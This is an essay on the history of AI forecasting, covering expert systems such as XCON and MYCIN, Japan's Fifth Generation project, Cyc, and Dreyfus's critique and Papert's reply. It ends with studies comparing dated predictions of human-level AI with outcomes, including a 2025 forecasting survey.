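John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote the expert system R1, later called XCON, for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). It went into regular use in 1980. DEC let customers order a computer as a long list of separate parts. R1 added any missing parts, such as cables, and worked out where each part should go in the cabinets. It worked forwards from the order to the finished layout and rarely had to undo a decision. The task suited rules unusually well because DEC had a catalogue of every part and could check an answer by assembling the machine.

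By 1986 R1 was saving DEC an estimated $40 million a year, according to a textbook passage that Muehlhauser quotes. Its savings were far from typical. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use, which together saved an estimated $10 million a year, an average of about $100,000 each.

### Writing, changing and trusting the rules

To build an expert system, a developer interviewed a specialist, wrote some rules, ran them on old cases and asked the specialist why any answers were wrong. This took a long time, partly because specialists, like chess masters, cannot list most of the knowledge they use. Researchers called this problem the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

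By 1982, INTERNIST, a University of Pittsburgh program that covered most of internal medicine, held descriptions of about 500 diseases. These had taken some 15 person-years to prepare, or about seven days per disease at 240 working days a year. MYCIN's rules grew from 200 to almost 500 by 1978, six years after the project began, but covered only two kinds of infection. Rules linked just 25 of the 120 organisms on its list directly to evidence, and the program relied on tables or earlier laboratory cultures for the rest.

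Companies tried to speed this up by selling "shells", which were expert systems with the rules removed so that customers could add their own. The shells did not sell well enough. Senator explains that most of the cost lay in collecting the knowledge, so customers wanted a program that already contained it. None of the four best-known companies in the business still exists.

An expert system's rules also had to be updated as knowledge in its field changed. *Specialized Explanations for Dosage Selection* (1980) notes that MYCIN needed continual updating as journals reported new uses and side effects of drugs. The designers hoped to make this easy by writing each rule as a separate piece of knowledge that people could change without touching the others, which was a reasonable plan for a system with a few hundred rules.

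XCON is the best evidence of what happened to expert systems with thousands of rules. It had fewer than 800 when DEC began to use it. In 1987 Elliot Soloway, Judith Bachant and Keith Jensen reported that it had 6,200, and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly 12 every working day, as DEC brought out new products. The program still worked well, but it was getting harder to change.

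The rules interfered with one another. When several rules fitted the same situation, XCON generally applied the one with the most specific conditions. A new rule written for one kind of cabinet could therefore override an old rule in orders that the new rule's writer had never considered, and nobody would find out until an order came out wrong. DEC responded by rewriting XCON in a new language that made people state what each group of rules was for and when it should apply. *Major Lessons from This Work* draws a similar lesson from MYCIN, whose rules all looked alike whether they recorded a definition, a cause or a coincidence, so the next person to edit a rule could not tell which it was.

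The most dangerous limit of these programs was that they failed suddenly outside their field, which McCarthy (1984) called brittleness in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*. If a doctor entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before that. The program had no information about death or about the need to treat the diarrhoea itself. It returned "unrecognized response" if the doctor entered that the patient was dead, or named a bacterium discovered after MYCIN was finished, such as the one that causes Legionnaires' disease.

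McCarthy thought a doctor would know to treat the diarrhoea, and that MYCIN did reasonably well as long as its user had common sense. This is a fair defence, but it limits who can safely use such a program. Yu and colleagues believed MYCIN would be most valuable to doctors with little experience of infectious disease, who would be least likely to notice a subtler mistake.

Human specialists also perform worse outside their field, but their performance declines more gradually, and they usually know it. To recognise a case it could not handle, an expert system would need knowledge about the world outside its rules, but programmers had been able to write the system only because they left that knowledge out. By 1988 the expert-systems boom was starting to collapse. Brooks (1988), in *AI*, a column for a manufacturing magazine, wrote that broadening what these programs could represent had been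 "frustratingly difficult".

### A billion inferences a second

The Fifth Generation plan treated computers as the part of the machine intelligence problem that engineers could fix. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry ran it as a ten-year project to build parallel machines for logical inference, according to the history site Brewminate. A committee under Tohru Moto-oka of the University of Tokyo had published the goals in 1981. The machines were to make between 100 million and a billion logical inferences a second, when the best existing computers managed perhaps 100,000. They were also to understand speech, answer questions and translate with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90 per cent accuracy, with people correcting the rest. The government eventually spent about 54 billion yen, or more than $400 million.

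An inference here is one application of a rule, such as "X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z". To find out whether Ann is Carol's grandparent, the computer looks up Ann's children and checks whether any of them is a parent of Carol. If Ann has four children, four processors can check one each at the same time. The Japanese researchers hoped to spread the work over a thousand processors by writing programs entirely in such rules.

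But many inferences have to wait for earlier ones. To trace a family back ten generations, the computer must find each generation before it can look for the next. If a share s of the work has to run in sequence, n processors speed up the whole by at most

1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/n)

With a tenth of the work in sequence, a thousand processors are only 9.9 times as fast as one.

Even a perfect speed-up would have done little for an expert system. At 100 million inferences a second, a computer could run through all of MYCIN's rules 200,000 times a second, but it would still recommend tetracycline for cholera. The speed would not have helped a developer interview a specialist or an engineer at DEC work out what a new rule might disturb. For problems that did need a long search, combinatorial explosion used up most of the gain. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University made the same objection in *The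 Dark Ages of AI*. He said people saw a few systems work and assumed that all it took was 30,000 rules and a faster machine.

The project achieved a good deal as engineering. By 1992 its institute in Tokyo had built five experimental parallel machines, the largest with 512 processors, and their best speeds were near the bottom of the target range. It had also designed a parallel logic language and an operating system, and trained many young researchers. One of its theorem provers settled several open questions in algebra, and another program reasoned about legal cases. But the project did not produce a machine that could converse, and speech and picture recognition had largely dropped out of the plan. Japanese computer makers showed little interest, and the government offered the software free to anyone. An archived encyclopedia article, *AI winter*, describes the original goals as having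 quietly disappeared.

The special hardware had also lost much of its advantage. American companies such as Symbolics sold workstations built for Lisp, the language of most AI research, but these machines also fell behind cheaper general-purpose computers that sold in far larger numbers.

### Cyc

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist who had taught at Stanford, thought that expert systems were brittle and their rules slow to write for the same reason: they lacked common-sense knowledge. A program that could fall back on general facts would not fail so abruptly, and a developer would not have to explain everything to it from scratch. In 1984 he began writing those facts down at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, which American companies had formed in response to the Fifth Generation project.

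Lenat's team wrote the facts in his program, Cyc, in formal logic so that the computer could combine them. If Cyc has the facts that sleeping people are not aware of their surroundings and that Fred is asleep, it can infer that Fred does not notice the rain. The team looked for missing facts by taking sentences from newspapers and encyclopedias and asking what a reader must already know to understand them.

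It was hard to state such facts without unwanted consequences. In a story Lenat liked to tell, Cyc had been given the facts that people have no electrical parts and that Fred was shaving with an electric razor. It treated Fred and the razor as one object and output a question about whether Fred was still a person while he shaved. Facts could also contradict each other, as "vampires do not exist" and "Dracula is a vampire" do. The team therefore divided Cyc into thousands of contexts, such as modern science or a particular novel, and required facts to agree only within each one. The computer then had to choose the right context for each question.

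In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. He expected that by the mid-1990s it would contain enough knowledge to learn most of the rest by reading, with people mainly answering its questions. When Vaughan Pratt of Stanford saw a demonstration in 1994, Cyc could find a photograph from a description that shared no words with its caption, which required some inference. But it was not ready for most of the long list of everyday questions Pratt had brought.

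Lenat worked on Cyc until he died in 2023. By then the project had taken roughly 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and Cyc held about 30 million facts and rules. The work was nearly six times what he had forecast, and the entries more than a hundred times as many, though many were simpler than the rules he had in mind in 1986. Cyc never progressed to learning mainly by reading. His company sold specialised applications to government agencies and businesses, and Senator suggests that Cyc may be the most significant product of the expert-systems boom. That assessment seems generous, because few other programs used Cyc, and language models learned much of the same knowledge from ordinary text.

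### The warning of 1984

Schank told the story of the property developer on a panel in Austin, at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Drew McDermott of Yale (not the McDermott who wrote R1) opened the panel with a worst case for the next five years. In this scenario, the Pentagon's driverless vehicles would fail to move, the Fifth Generation would go nowhere, every start-up would fail, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects because nobody would pay for AI. He said some people called this the "AI Winter". He did not think this outcome was very likely, "nor even a milder version of it".

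Something like a milder version of this happened. The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987, and in 1988 the Pentagon's Strategic Computing Initiative cancelled new spending on AI, according to *AI winter*. That article attributes the 1984 warning to Schank and Minsky, but the transcript does not list Minsky among the speakers. Japan kept funding the Fifth Generation project until 1992.

Schank had learned the most from earlier failures. Ten years before, Eugene Charniak, who wrote about Jack's kite, had told him that he was promising too much, and Schank had answered that he could do it all in ten years. He now admitted that he had not done it and might not in fifty. He expected trouble to come from large companies that had staffed their AI groups with people who had read a book or two. He thought that when those groups disappointed, the companies' presidents would complain to the Secretary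 of Defense.

The other speakers were more hopeful. John McDermott argued that customers whose expectations were too high would become better informed. Ron Ohlander, who managed AI research for the Defense Department's research agency, was asked about a speech-recognition programme the agency had cut in the 1970s. Four years before the cuts of 1988, he put the chances of another such cut at "nil". Chandrasekaran recalled the failure of machine translation but thought the comparison was wrong, because AI now rested on more ideas.

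Someone in the audience then asked which expert systems of the past five years were in successful use, apart from R1, which was "fast becoming ancient history". John McDermott named several, including a few more at DEC, but he could not say how much anyone used the ones outside DEC or how much money they saved. An employee of a large company told the panel that his four-person AI group had already begun to avoid the term "AI".

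## Why the ceilings were missed and who saw them

Seven of the eight forecasts in this table had a deadline, and none of the seven came true in time. Most of the projects hit more than one ceiling, so the table lists only the main ones.

| Forecast | Date due | Kind of ceiling | Had anyone named it? | What lifted it | Date met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: a machine that judges identify at most 70% of the time | about 2000 | missing knowledge, too little computing power | In part, by Turing in the same paper | training on enormous amounts of text | about 2023 |
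| Dostert, 1954: translation in important technical fields | 1957 to 1959 | missing knowledge, too many possible readings | In part, by Wiener in 1947 | learning from existing translations and other text | about half a century late |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer as chess champion | November 1967 | growth in the number of possibilities | Yes, by Shannon in 1950 | alpha-beta search and faster chips | 1997 |
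| Rosenblatt, 1958: machines that read handwriting, obey speech and translate it | none | a method that could not represent the answer, too little data | No, though Rosenblatt described it in 1961 | back-propagation, large sets of examples, faster chips | from 1989, starting with handwritten digits |
| Shannon, 1960: a robot like those of science fiction | 1970 to 1975 | no general way to learn, too little computing power | Yes, by Shannon in 1953 | neural networks, so far only in part | not met |
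| Simon, 1960: machines able to do any work a man can do | 1980 | missing common-sense knowledge, growth in possibilities | In part, in the Dartmouth proposal of 1955 | training on text, so far only in part | not met |
| Papert, 1966: a program that names the objects in a camera picture | end of August 1966 | missing knowledge, too little computing power | Yes, by Selfridge and Neisser in 1960 | training on labelled photographs | 2012 to 2015 |
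| Fifth Generation planners, 1981: machines that understand speech, answer questions and translate | 1992 | missing knowledge | Yes, by Bar-Hillel in 1960 and Lighthill in 1972 | training on text and recorded speech | largely by the early 2020s |

In seven of the eight cases, somebody had already pointed out at least part of the obstacle, and Turing and Shannon had done so for their own predictions. These warnings did little to make the predicted dates more accurate, because nobody knew how large the obstacle was.

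### What people could have calculated

Anyone who had read Shannon's chess paper could work out how fast the search tree grows, but not how well rules of thumb would cut it down. In 1955 Newell wrote that his proposed chess methods were so complicated that "it is impossible to predict whether they will work", as Dreyfus reports in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). Over the next two years, the Logic Theorist proved its theorems, and a program at Los Alamos beat a weak player on a six-by-six board. In 1957 Newell and Simon predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years.

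Other limits needed mathematics that did not exist yet. In 1957 nobody could have shown that proving theorems and planning routes belong to one family of problems with no known fast method, because Cook and Karp did not do that work until 1971 and 1972. Rosenblatt could describe the problem of training a middle layer, but the general calculation that solves it dates from 1970. But anyone could have shown in 1958 that a single perceptron unit cannot compute exclusive-or, because the proof takes only four inequalities.

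Some obstacles appeared only in large systems. The Georgetown translation program had six rules, which make 15 pairs, so Garvin could check by hand whether any two interfered. DEC's XCON began regular use with fewer than 800 rules, or at most about 320,000 pairs. By 1987 it had 6,200 rules and more than 19 million pairs, which meant about eight times as many rules and sixty times as many possible conflicts. The need for common-sense knowledge was also hard to judge from a small system. SHRDLU needed so little of it that its success didn't show how much a program working in a kitchen would need.

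### The usual explanations

The most common reason people missed the ceilings was that they extrapolated from a first success. A 1982 Fortune article, which Muehlhauser quotes, called this the "first-step fallacy". A good example is the geometry program that Herbert Gelernter wrote at IBM in 1959. It proved that a triangle ABC with AB equal to AC has equal angles at B and C. The proof compares triangle ABC with the same triangle relabelled ACB. AB matches AC, AC matches AB and BC matches CB, so the angle at B equals the angle at C.

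The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby wrote that the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had failed to notice this proof. Dreyfus looked it up and found it credited to Pappus, who lived around AD 300. Gelernter was just as hopeful. In 1960 he wrote that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory in three years, but by 1963 they were not doing so.

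People extrapolated too much from the early successes of the Georgetown demonstration, the Logic Theorist and R1. But Turing had no early success to extrapolate from, and neither did the planners of the Summer Vision Project, since pattern recognition had been hard from the start. Extrapolation is not always a mistake either, as chess programs did keep improving with faster computers once programmers had a method that could use the speed.

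Many forecasters also judged a task's difficulty by how hard people find it. Armstrong and colleagues partly explain the confidence of the Dartmouth proposal this way, and the explanation fits forecasts about translation, vision and everyday knowledge. Even Bar-Hillel, the leading sceptic about machine translation, underestimated how hard it would be to build a machine that reads print. He quoted a colleague's claim from August 1957 that a device would read a whole page at a glance in about two years, then passed on an estimate, current when he was writing, of five years for a reliable machine. In 1963 Anthony Oettinger of Harvard could see no versatile print reader coming.

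The explanation works less well for chess, which everyone knew was hard, and it does not fit Simon, who expected eyes, hands and legs to take longer to automate than thinking.

The lack of a theory of computational complexity does not seem to have been the main reason the forecasts failed. Forecasts of human-level AI did become rare at about the time Cook and Karp supplied such a theory, but the researchers Muehlhauser quotes had learned from their programs, not from theorems. The computer designer Danny Hillis remembered finding MIT's laboratory in "explosive growth" in 1974, but a few years later he saw that its simple demonstrations had been only simple demonstrations. In 1981, ten years after Cook's paper, the Japanese planners still proposed to get much of the way to their goal with faster inference. Complexity theory can be used to estimate how long a search will take, but it does not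 help with knowledge that no one has written down.

Competition for money encouraged exaggeration. Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, said in 1982 that when funding was scarce "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". The Navy welcomed publicity for the perceptron for similar reasons. But Papert's plan for the summer of 1966 was a working memo for the people who would carry it out, and it was as over-optimistic as anything in the newspapers. Dreyfus noticed that the field was falling short of its own members' expectations, not those of outsiders. Money and the press better explain how widely the forecasts spread than why anyone believed them.

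Later writers have also chosen the boldest quotations. Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate the early hype, which he says peaked between 1956 and 1973. He suspects that researchers who doubted rapid progress had less reason to write about it than the optimists did. Some well-known papers were cautious. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wrote in 1960 that a study group advising the Air Force did not expect machines to do much thinking of military significance on their own before 1980. He allowed five years to develop close cooperation between people and computers and 15 to use it, though the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

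The table above has the same bias, since several of its forecasts are famous because they failed. This selection makes the field's record look worse than it was, but it cannot explain why Simon, who was as well informed as anyone, was wrong by decades.

The state of forecasting also made confidence easy. The 1950s and 1960s were a high point for long-range forecasting, and RAND published a celebrated study of expert predictions in 1964. Most of the research showing how badly experts make such predictions came much later.

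### Dreyfus's report for RAND

Hubert Dreyfus taught philosophy at MIT, and his brother Stuart worked with computers at RAND. According to Brey (2001), this connection led RAND to hire Hubert as a consultant to evaluate the AI programme that Newell and Simon headed. RAND published his evaluation in December 1965, with a notice that the views were his own.

Dreyfus found that work on game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition began with early success on simple tasks or poor results on hard ones, then brought diminishing returns, though he admitted that pattern recognition had no easy early success. He compared the researchers to alchemists, who spent centuries trying to make gold because they had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt, and to a man who climbs a tree and reports progress towards the moon.

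His explanation was that people process information in three ways that programs could not copy.

Dreyfus illustrated what he called fringe consciousness with a chess player thinking aloud, who began by saying that he noticed an undefended rook and only then started working through moves. Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that a person considers fewer than 100 positions before moving, so the player could hardly have found the rook by checking every piece and every defender. Dreyfus concluded that the player had first "zeroed in" on part of the board, guided by things at the edge of his attention, and that only the second stage, "counting out", resembled what a program did.

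People can also tell what is essential to a problem. Newell, Shaw and Simon had written a program that planned logic proofs by ignoring minor changes, such as swapping "P or Q" for "Q or P". But they had sorted the program's twelve rules themselves, labeling eight essential and four inessential. Dreyfus thought the sorting was the part that needed insight. A program that sorted the rules would need its own list of what mattered, another program would have to supply that list, and so on without end.

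The third ability was tolerating ambiguity. To score a chess position, a program needs an exact definition of "danger". Whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is ahead and whether either side threatens checkmate, and some of these factors depend on which pieces are in danger. A person defines danger only as exactly as the move requires. Dreyfus expected a program either to use a crude definition and play badly, or to reason in a circle.

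On this basis he divided intelligent activity into four areas. He thought digital computers could manage rote association and simple formal tasks such as elementary logic and checkers, but would make only slight progress in complex formal tasks such as chess. They could not handle everyday activity, including ordinary language. He wrote that "the boundary is near", and that significant progress in the last two areas would need an entirely different sort of computer, of which the brain was the only example.

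Much of Dreyfus's criticism was very good. Seven years before Lighthill, he saw that success on small, fully specified problems did not predict success on others, and he explained why. His account of chess has held up especially well. AlphaZero works in much the same two stages, with its network picking out promising moves and its search working through what follows from them.

But AlphaZero runs on digital chips. Muehlhauser, who finds the report's criticisms largely correct and "quite impressive in hindsight", argues that by "digital computer" Dreyfus meant one programmed with the methods of the time. That reading is hard to reconcile with the report's conclusion, where Dreyfus advises researchers to give up on building intelligent machines directly for now and to hope for "non-digital automata" in the long run. Dreyfus showed that people do not think by following explicit rules, but this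 does not mean that a computer, which does follow rules, cannot be trained to do what people do.

His practical advice, that people and computers should work together, was better. He thought a chess player who could have a machine count out the possible moves would be a formidable opponent. Forty years later, in 2005, two amateurs using ordinary computers won an online tournament that allowed computer help, against teams that included grandmasters.

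### Papert's reply

According to Brey, Newell and Simon criticised the report vigorously. The most detailed answer came from Papert at MIT, whose draft memo *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) went through the report's argument almost line by line and was just as rude.

Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play "even amateur chess", and twice told the story of one that lost to a ten-year-old in 1960. In 1967 Papert arranged for him to play Greenblatt's program Mac Hack, and it beat him. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with Dreyfus's sentence as the only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact about 1965, not making a prediction. That is true of the sentence by itself, but he had used it as evidence that progress was near its limit, and within two years a program had passed the point where he thought progress had stopped.

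He was also wrong about checkers. He put it in the easy area because he thought a program could explore all possibilities as many as twenty moves deep. Papert took seven as a plausible number of legal moves per turn, which gives 7^20, or about 8 × 10^16 end points. Counting them at one instruction each would have taken an IBM 704 about 63,000 years. Checkers and chess differ in degree, with about seven choices per turn in checkers and thirty in chess, and Samuel's checkers program played well without a full search.

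Dreyfus had argued that computers have limits by imagining one that bets on horses. It could never examine every fact that might matter, such as whether a horse is allergic to goldenrod, so it would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Papert answered that no gambler could examine every fact either, so Dreyfus was setting a test that only a superhuman could pass.

Papert's most important objection was that Dreyfus had judged all digital computers by the "puny machines" of their first decade and never asked what a thousand or a million times the capacity would do. Papert wrote that Dreyfus's theory took account of no number between "twenty" and "enormous". This was a strong reply in 1968 and looks stronger now, since Deep Blue and the ImageNet winner both depended on such an increase in capacity. Papert did not apply the same reasoning the next year, when he and Minsky published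 their judgment that perceptrons with more layers would be a sterile extension, though nobody had tried those on large machines either.

The memo is less convincing on stagnation and on Simon. Papert denied that the field had stagnated. He said it was a young science turning to specialised problems, much as aviation had moved on from inventors who built and flew whole aeroplanes. Some of that was true, but five years later Lighthill found that the specialised work had produced little. Papert also thought it was easier to accuse Simon of underestimating the field's prospects than of exaggerating them, though he dated the memo January 1968, two months after Simon's deadline for a computer chess champion.

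For a long time, the evidence favored Dreyfus's distrust of heuristics. He observed that in every comparison anyone had made, programs without these rules of thumb did at least as well as programs with them. Slate and Atkin reached the same conclusion about chess in 1973. Armstrong and colleagues list this distrust among his minor errors, which seems unfair, because hand-written heuristics never worked well enough in chess. But he did not foresee that a program searching without them could beat the world champion.

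### Pierce and Taube

In a 1961 lecture at MIT, John Pierce of Bell Laboratories began by saying that he was no expert on computers, then described what they did badly. In the discussion, McCarthy told him that his general picture was "almost completely false" because it was static and relied on the machines and methods of the day. Pierce answered, "I am not at all converted by what Dr. McCarthy has said," and replied to him point by point.

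Minsky then offered his bets on reading print and handwriting. Pierce asked how long he would have to wait, and remarked on the "wonderful tendency" to talk about future things that nobody can prove will not happen. He closed by quoting the head of NASA, who had said on television that in his agency's programme "each step is based on the next".

McCarthy was right that the picture was static, since the machines of 1961 were a poor guide to those of 2026. But Pierce wanted a date and a reason, which he didn't get, and had made no claim about what was impossible. He was not an extreme sceptic, either. Edward Moore had drawn a chart that ranked scientists by how closely they thought computers resembled brains, and Shannon placed Pierce near the centre and himself slightly on the hopeful side.

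Mortimer Taube, a librarian who published a book against AI the same year, had a weaker case. He argued that machines could not be intelligent because of Gödel's theorem, which says that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. Muehlhauser replies that brains are intelligent without violating the theorem, so machines might be too. The philosopher J. R. Lucas published a related argument in 1961. Armstrong and colleagues point out that it assumes a working program is more like a perfect logical system than like a person, who makes mistakes and contradicts himself.

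Taube also held that translation needs intuition, because the words of two languages do not match one to one, and that computers have no intuition. Bar-Hillel started from a similar difficulty, but he specified what computers were missing, such as knowledge of the size of a toy box, so others could see what a solution would have to supply. Taube even seemed to argue that machines could not learn, while admitting that some programs already learned to play games, and Muehlhauser stopped reading Taube's book after four chapters.

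Some of the best criticism came from people inside the field. Oettinger, who had built one of the first mechanical dictionaries, was calling the outlook for fully automatic, high-quality translation "grim" by 1963. His laboratory dropped its work on Russian and turned to English grammar. Selfridge and Neisser wrote that no program could yet generate its own tests for recognising a pattern, and that artificial intelligence would "remain tainted with artifice" until one could. This fairly describes the limit that neural networks later removed. In 1962 Newell listed the problems of organising his own programs and admitted that most were at least partly unsolved.

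### Whom to believe in 1965

According to Armstrong and colleagues, the Dartmouth proposal would have looked more reliable than Dreyfus by every reasonable measure, yet Dreyfus was closer to the truth. Between them, the proposal's four authors had built computers, written programs and founded information theory. They knew from experience what machines could do, and they broke their problem into parts. Dreyfus had no technical background and was rude about those who had one, and his field, philosophy, had contributed little to AI outside logic.

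Comparing the Dartmouth proposal with Dreyfus is a little unfair to the proposal, which was written in 1955, when the field had almost no results. Dreyfus drew on ten more years of evidence. By 1965 readers could weigh this outsider against the experts on more than reputation, because he was largely quoting the experts' own reports of trouble. Armstrong and colleagues think computer scientists should at least have started watching whether the cycle of success, excitement and stalling continued.

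Muehlhauser thinks that if he had studied the question at the time for fewer than 15 hours, mostly with optimists such as Simon and Minsky, he might well have shared their optimism. With more than 40 hours, he would probably have ended up closer to the views of Shannon and Pierce. He admits he cannot be sure, because he knows how the predictions turned out.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

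Single cases can mislead, so Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined many forecasts together. Two researchers had searched the literature published since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to one year, using the middle of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50 per cent chance, or the median answer from a group of experts. He also recorded whether each forecaster was an expert.

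Forecasters did not agree on dates, and their predictions were often fifty years apart. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for everyone else. Both groups favoured dates 16 to 25 years ahead, which made up 21 of 62 expert forecasts (34 per cent) and 13 of 33 others (39 per cent). The 15 forecasts that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

The evidence does not support the popular joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Researchers could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 forecasts, and only 12 of those fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

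The results fit earlier research on experts, who do well at repetitive tasks with quick feedback and badly at unique ones without it. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind", which takes only work and money and is fairly predictable, from "insight", which needs a new idea and can't be dated in advance. Their example of an insight is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Chess after 1973 was mostly grind, while conversation and vision needed several new ideas first.

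The sample has serious limits. One person chose all the dates. With only 62 forecasts by experts and 33 by others, a difference of twenty percentage points between the groups could go undetected. The failed forecasts could hardly have included many distant dates, because a forecast made in 1970 for 2040 could not have failed by 2012. Muehlhauser examined a later version of the collection, with 65 forecasts by individuals, and found it far from diverse. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists of the 1990s, and 23 from one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. (He counts 29 others, which must be a slip for 19.) The organisation behind the search had ties to the second group and to the website that published most of the interviews.

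Forecasts based on a trend may do better. In a 1999 book, the inventor Ray Kurzweil made a long list of predictions for 2009, mostly by extending the growth of computing power. Armstrong and colleagues split them into 172 statements and had nine volunteers judge them, allowing two extra years for them to come true. The volunteers rated 42 per cent true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false, and could not classify the rest. The researchers found this impressive for such specific claims. Kurzweil rated himself much higher, counting 102 of 108 predictions as correct in one review and 127 of 147 in another. Simon also overrated his record, saying in 1994 that only his chess prediction had failed.

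### Forecasters put to the test in 2025

Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey about where AI would stand at the end of that year. The research group Epoch AI compared their median answers with what happened, which provides one check on whether later optimists were wrong in the same direction as the early ones.

| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
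| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: computer-security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
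| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Forecasters were close on two of the five tests, too low on two and too high on one, SWE-bench Verified. An audit that OpenAI published in February 2026 suggests that flaws in the test partly explain the overestimate, since it found faulty checks in at least 16 per cent of the problems.

The respondents' largest miss was revenue, which came to almost twice their forecast. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the correct one would have produced only $19.2 billion. They also gave a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating from "medium" to "high" for the risk that its models could help people make biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI did raise it. Epoch AI cites another study in which biology experts and experienced forecasters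 drastically underestimated how much models could help with this.

Most of these forecasters were recruited through one organisation's newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Such a group was likely to expect too much, yet it underestimated the companies' sales. The large 2023 survey of AI researchers also suggests that forecasts had been too cautious, since the researchers' combined date for such machines moved 13 years earlier in a single year. If they had been too optimistic the year before, the date should have moved later.

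So the early failures are weak evidence that a present-day forecast is too early. They are much better evidence that it is uncertain, as Armstrong and Sotala also concluded. The survey cannot settle whether such a forecast is too early, because predicting a test score one year ahead is much easier than what Simon tried in 1957. The forecasters of 2025 had a recent score and a trend to work from, and they got an answer within twelve months. Forecasters of human-level AI still have no such feedback. Respondents who expected it by 2030 and those who expected it later did about equally well on the one-year questions, so their scores give no reason to prefer either date.
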